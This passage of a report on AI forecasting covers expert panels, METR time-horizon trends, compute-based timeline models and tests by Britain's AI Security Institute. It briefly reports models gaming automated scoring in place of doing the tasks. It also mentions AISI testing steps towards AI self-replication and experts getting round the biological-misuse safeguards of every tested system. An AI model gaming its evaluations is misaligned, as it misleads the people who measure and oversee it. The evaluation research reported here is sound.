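Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue, and even the median did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited such rules because they asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, an agency that wants a forecast of something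 measurable should first extend the existing trend, which takes almost no effort, and then check whether a panel improves on it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in mid-2025. It recruits the kinds of people a ministry might consult, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. At launch it had 119 respondents who work on AI policy and 68 economists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison. The Institute sends panelists a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly once a month. They give probabilities and explain their reasoning, and many of the questions will have answers within a year or two.

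Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consults only one expert therefore misses about half of the variation, even if that expert is candid about their doubts. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence.

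In the eighth wave, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group, as they were in 2022, although the 2022 project had different members. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement sets the bar for AGI at beating 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote sets it higher, at "top human performance".

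The question leaves the panel to decide when AGI has arrived, so nobody has to write a test years in advance that a clever but narrow system might pass. But the date depends on who is on the panel, and panelists may raise their standards as AI improves. Questions like this are also easy to misreport. An early LEAP question asked panelists to predict how their colleagues would describe the state of AI in 2030, and the average expert thought 23% of them would choose a scenario of rapid progress. The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability that the scenario would occur, then corrected its report after readers objected.

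LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can separate changes in opinion from changes in who responds more cleanly than the surveys of AI researchers can. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's ratings moved by less than one level, while 11% of participants lowered theirs by more than one level.

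Other waves have covered things that ministries budget for. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Wave 9 included a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Wave 10 covered possible gains in health, longevity and wealth.

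### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that shows a community forecast and updates it as people revise their answers. On 26 July 2026, the community forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. The second question sets harder tests, including assembling a model car. The community's predictions have moved earlier as AI has improved, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

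Metaculus's 2032 date is 18 years before the LEAP experts' 2050, but the two groups were forecasting different things. A system could pass Metaculus's list of tests without meeting LEAP's requirement that it be able to outperform top professionals in every desk job. Anyone can join Metaculus at any time, so part of the movement in its dates may come from new participants with different views.

### The record on short-range questions

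Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 took part. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about the pace of AI than most researchers. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
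|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
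| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, though the FrontierMath result makes them look more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors largely cancelled out.

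Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench. Some did not extend the existing trend, while others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and it grew nearly fivefold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Even tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. I would give this error more weight than the benchmark results when judging how well forecasters anticipate AI's economic effects, because revenue at least shows that customers are paying. However, it doesn't measure how much useful work they get in return.

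Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to condemn the method, but the largest error was on weapons, the risk for which late preparation by governments would be most harmful. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Governments that tie their questions to a company's safety framework also risk being left with questions that can't be resolved.

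Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges would contain it. The share that did was between 70% and 87% for each of the five benchmarks but only 58% for revenue. Participants were wrong about revenue on average, and too many of them were also too sure of their answers.

LEAP has a shorter record, and so far its experts look too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But a reader commented that the section had only 15 problems,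 so 33% meant solving five of them. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The 2026 forecast was too low, but a few more solved problems on such a small test are weak evidence about programming ability in general.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so about five-sixths of the increase expected by December had happened within 18 days. The timing of a single release can produce a jump like this, so it does not prove the forecast wrong, but the forecast leaves very little room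 for further progress in the rest of the year.

LEAP's experts and the 2022 participants underestimated benchmark progress, while the AI Digest group mostly did not. Because the projects asked different questions in different years, this difference does not show that people who expect advanced AI soon are better forecasters. The AI Digest data allow a fairer comparison within one group.

### Does short-range accuracy help with long-range dates?

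Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by 2030, but Epoch AI found that a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. This result is less direct evidence about AGI dates, since someone can expect AGI early and still think it will be safe.

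One reason is that forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. They differ mainly on how strongly benchmark progress indicates progress towards AI that can do everything people do.

A result can help decide between two views only if the people who hold them gave it different probabilities. Suppose an official finds an early and a late view of AGI equally credible, and the early camp gave a benchmark result a 60% chance while the late camp gave it 50%. If the result occurs, the official should favour the early view by 6 to 5, or about 55% to 45%. If both camps had said 60%, the official would have learned nothing about which to believe.

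The next large batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds in favour of the experts' view rise ninefold. Both groups thought it far more likely that he would not, but that outcome would hardly help anyone choose between them, because it would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by only about 9% (0.99 divided by 0.91).

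Scored forecasts can be good evidence for a policy that takes a year or less to put in place, provided someone compares them with a simple trend. An official considering a ten-year power project has the panel's opinion about AGI but no record showing that its members forecast well that far ahead.

### A forecast from eleven people

An agency that needs an answer quickly can hold a small workshop instead of building a platform. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held one for *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, on whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. They brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and used a method called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". They gave the participants data on whether governments or private companies had led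 comparable projects, such as the computer and the atomic bomb.

Workshop participants gave an average probability of 34% that a US government-led project would be the first to build and acquire AI at a level called AIR-10. This assumes that such AI is first developed in the United States by 2035, so the participants did not forecast when, or whether, it will arrive. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. On average, participants thought the right figure was very likely to be between 11% and 61% (their 90% interval).

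Workshop participants also split the 34% by type of project. They thought a government-led consortium was the most likely, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. If the government did lead, they gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such a project, on the same assumption about 2035. A defence ministry might find that figure more useful than the 34%.

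One member can noticeably shift a small group's average. If one of the eleven had said 80% instead of 30%, the average would have risen by about 4.5 percentage points. An agency copying the method could run it with two separate groups to see how far their answers differ, and have each person write down an estimate before the discussion so that the most senior member does not sway the others' initial estimates. It could also add a few questions that will be resolved within a year, such as whether Congress will fund a particular programme, so that it can score the participants' forecasts before inviting them back.

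## Measured trends and the models that turn them into dates

In the 2022 tournament, even the median forecast did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. For advanced AI, forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To get a date from it, a forecaster must choose how fast the horizon will grow, how reliable the AI must be, and how long a task it must complete to count as advanced.

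### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock. The original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one, the person picks out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). In others, they fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or make a program for testing share trades run much faster (8 hours). A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of 2 and 8 hours make a 4-hour task.
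2. AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, the fitted chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).
4. They read off h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.86, the model succeeds at half of 10-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

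A 10-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

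### What METR has found

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger version of the test with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The first five values below come from that release. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a researcher who now works at METR.

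| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

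The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the news site The Information.

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Time Horizon 1.1 gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. The new set lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between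 them steeper.

### A worked extrapolation

If the horizon doubles every D days, the time it needs to grow from one length to another is

time = D × log₂(target ÷ start)

The following illustration starts in March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, and uses a target of 167 hours, about one working month. Kwa and colleagues chose that target partly because a new employee typically becomes useful after about a month. The starting point is 16 hours at 50% success, which leaves 3.4 doublings to reach the target, and 3.1 hours at 80% success, which leaves 5.8.

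| Assumed doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 300 days: January 2027 | 510 days: August 2027 |
| 4 months | 410 days: about May 2027 | 700 days: February 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 665 days: January 2028 | 1,130 days: April 2029 |

The earliest and latest dates are 27 months apart, although every cell describes the same AI model and the same target. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, and at that rate it would reach the target in two years. An official who wants to know when AI could do such work with little supervision should start from the 80% column, although the AI would still fail one attempt in five. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

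The November result offers a rough check on the rates. Starting from 16 hours in March, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in July if it doubled every 89 days, in late August if it doubled every four months, and at the end of November if it doubled every 196 days. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which favours the faster trends, but only weakly, because METR gave the 16 hours as a lower bound and changed its tasks between the two results. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, it would take 2.1 more doublings to reach a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in about April 2027.

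Past extrapolations have tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in mid-2029. They noted that the trend from 2024 on would bring the date forward to around 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Astra reached roughly 40 hours almost four months before the end of the year.

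The fast trend could still end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing budgets. Once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as the budgets, so the post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues say that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

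### What can break the inference

METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

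The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of human time, and their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they worry about forecasts because nobody knows whether difficulty will level off again for tasks lasting weeks, which would let AI advance through them quickly, or rise steeply.

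Cheating has a larger effect than either of these problems. Because a program scores the attempts, a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR looks for such attempts using keyword searches, AI reviewers and manual checks, but then has to decide how to count them. Its June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted them. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

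Even when an AI completes one of METR's original tasks without cheating, this shows only that it can do a self-contained task with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones, which suggests that messiness delays AI's progress without stopping it.

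The timed workers were also new to each task. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A "10-hour task" may therefore be an hour or two of work for an experienced employee.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and these show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends would suggest horizons 41 and 33 times longer. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index and adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Contractors' slowness could also explain part of the gap, since dividing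 OpenAI's 33 by METR's factor of 5 to 18 leaves about 2 to 7.

If real work merely lagged behind by a constant factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's success rates on harder work look less discouraging. The Russian technology site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

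- On research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46%.
- On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents now succeed more often on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can complete at that success rate more than doubled within the year. The length they can complete at an 80% success rate could grow more slowly if they keep failing at some kinds of work regardless of length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may also have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved.

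For its November update, METR gave models work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years or decades by the end of 2026 for software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. A single model can thus have horizons of minutes, a week and years on different kinds of work, so a briefing that quotes one should say which kind it covers.

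### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it relies less on any one set of tasks. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the difference between them predicts how well the model does on the benchmark. Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark place the two on the same scale, so the index can still track progress after models have mastered the older tests.

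On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch found that growth nearly doubled after April 2024, to about 15 points a year, and its latest estimate is 14 points a year. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The disadvantage is that its points have no meaning outside the index. An official can picture a week's work but not 167 points, and no score marks the arrival of AGI. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the index rises by 14 to 16.4 points a year, the rule implies a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured.

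Whether the slope looks steady also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR investigation reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* comments that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but the internal ones do not. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

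### Biological anchors

Before forecasters had a trend in AI abilities to extend, they worked from computing power. The best-known model of this kind is "biological anchors", which Cotra set out in a 2020 draft report. She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and started with how much computation it would take to train.

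Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so she based her estimates on comparisons with biology. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The anchors in between were estimates for training an artificial network of roughly the brain's capacity. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected the price of computing, the most anyone would spend on training, and how much better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely when a developer can afford the required computation.

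Suppose training needs 10³² operations and the largest affordable run today uses 10²⁶, a gap of six factors of ten. If cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together narrow that gap by half a factor of ten a year, closing it takes 12 years. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds two years, and Cotra's anchors differed by 17 factors of ten.

Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The approach made its assumptions explicit when there was little else to extrapolate, but its answer rested on analogies that nobody could test. According to Sarma and colleagues, most compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s.

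### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, bases its forecasts on both computing power and measured AI abilities. Its model estimates when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is much narrower than AGI. The project also forecasts a later one, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

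The model tracks effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. The model assumes a time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and uses METR's trend to convert it into a level of effective compute. It then simulates growth towards that level many times with different inputs, and in these simulations AI speeds up the research as it improves. The forecast probability is the share of simulations that reach the milestone by a given year.

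Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and his co-author Eli Lifland adjust the results by their own judgement. Their medians have moved in both directions:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |

News coverage presented the December forecast as a delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described it as about three years later than the original prediction, with superintelligence now due in 2034. That overstated the change, because 2027 was the scenario's year, not the authors' median. When they published the scenario, their earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone, and Lifland's median was 2030. Kokotajlo said that their timelines had already been longer than 2027 and were now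 "a bit longer still". They have since revised one input downwards, their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

Three months later the dates moved back toward the present, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. The forecasters switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and added newly measured models. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

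By a simplified calculation, the faster doubling time accounts for three-quarters of Kokotajlo's shift, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. In April 2026 the 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper that extends METR's trend, counts a working year as 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon would then take 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The faster doubling time comes from measurements, while the lower requirement reflects one person's impression of one model.

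The total is still 42 months, which would put the Automated Coder in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier because his model lets the doubling time shrink as AI improves. One of the main disputes among experts is whether automated research speeds itself up this way.

By August the forecasters considered the time-horizon method weak, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added one method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from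 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

Present uplift is uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

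All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values. Lifland has attributed the biggest difference between his judgement and Kokotajlo's to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding is heading.

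Since August the group has stated that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. An official considering such a slowdown can use them as a baseline to compare with a forecast that assumes one.

### What outsiders have checked

Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, vary the inputs openly and compare predictions with results, as happens in climate and economic modelling. So far the checks have been partial. A METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The simplified version helps show which parts of the model most affect its results, but it can share the original's mistakes because it is built on the same reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian tested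 METR's measurements, which the model uses as inputs, but not the dates it produces.

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-wrote the timelines forecast behind AI 2027, expected coding automation to take about three times as long as its co-authors did, according to a page that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

Forum users have compared the scenario's curve with new results. In August 2025 a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would close the gap that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours the following spring. The curve was roughly five months early, a much smaller error than GPT-5's result had suggested.

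By all accounts, the Automated Coder has not arrived yet, so nobody can score the model's main prediction. But anyone can already test how sensitive the predicted date is to the model's inputs by entering their own values on the AI Futures Project's website. A ministry's statisticians could start with the present-day uplift, for which published estimates range from 1.04 to 4.

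## Government institutes that test AI systems

A ministry that relies on measurements from METR or AI companies can check very few of them itself, so some governments have hired their own researchers to test AI systems, sometimes before their public release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded agency of this kind in the world, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AISI has run similar tests on successive generations of models, so officials can see how fast the scores are rising.

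### How Britain built its institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. One purpose was to ensure the country was "not caught off guard by progress at the frontier of AI", according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. AISI's results therefore help policymakers judge when AI gains particular dangerous capabilities, but they are less useful for judging when AGI might arrive, because AISI does not try to test everything AGI would have to do.

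The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its founders designed it to work, in its own words, "like a startup in the government". It has more than 100 technical staff from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

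The department, DSIT for short, gave AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million for each of the four years after that. Mint lists a grant of £240 million alongside an annual budget of £66 million, but the grant is probably the planned funding for those four years, which adds up to the same amount. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends the additional money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will be £100 million a year. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth more than £1.5 billion.

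Even so, AISI would struggle to match what AI companies can pay. Suppose that 100 specialists could each earn £500,000 a year at a company. Matching those salaries would cost £50 million, or five-sixths of the £60 million a year that DSIT had planned. AISI therefore has to attract people who will accept less money for reasons such as public service or the chance to work on unreleased models.

AISI gets those models through agreements with the companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind, since expanded. It has no power to demand the models. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

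### What the tests have found

For its first two years AISI shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published a summary of its tests on more than 30 models, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from which these figures come:

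| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks for someone with less than a year's experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Cyber tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience | No completions before 2025 | First completions in 2025 |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
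| Simplified steps towards an AI copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40% below the experts, 2022 | About 60% above, 2025 |

Most of these scores are hard to extrapolate because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A score that rises from 5% to 40% in two years cannot keep rising at that rate for another four, because it would reach 110%. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no such limit in principle, so AISI uses it to measure the pace of progress.

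AISI also tested how much AI helps people, which the table doesn't measure, by asking non-experts to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have, not 94% (4.7 times 20%). For a ministry worried about misuse, this result is more informative than an exam score, although a person with a feasible protocol would still have to carry it out.

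AISI also tests safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get round the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI has still found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested. Better safeguards can therefore delay when many people are able to use a dangerous capability, but officials should not count on a long delay.

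### How repeated tests become a forecast

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has adapted METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To measure how fast models are improving, it fits an exponential curve to the 80% time horizon of the best model at each date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

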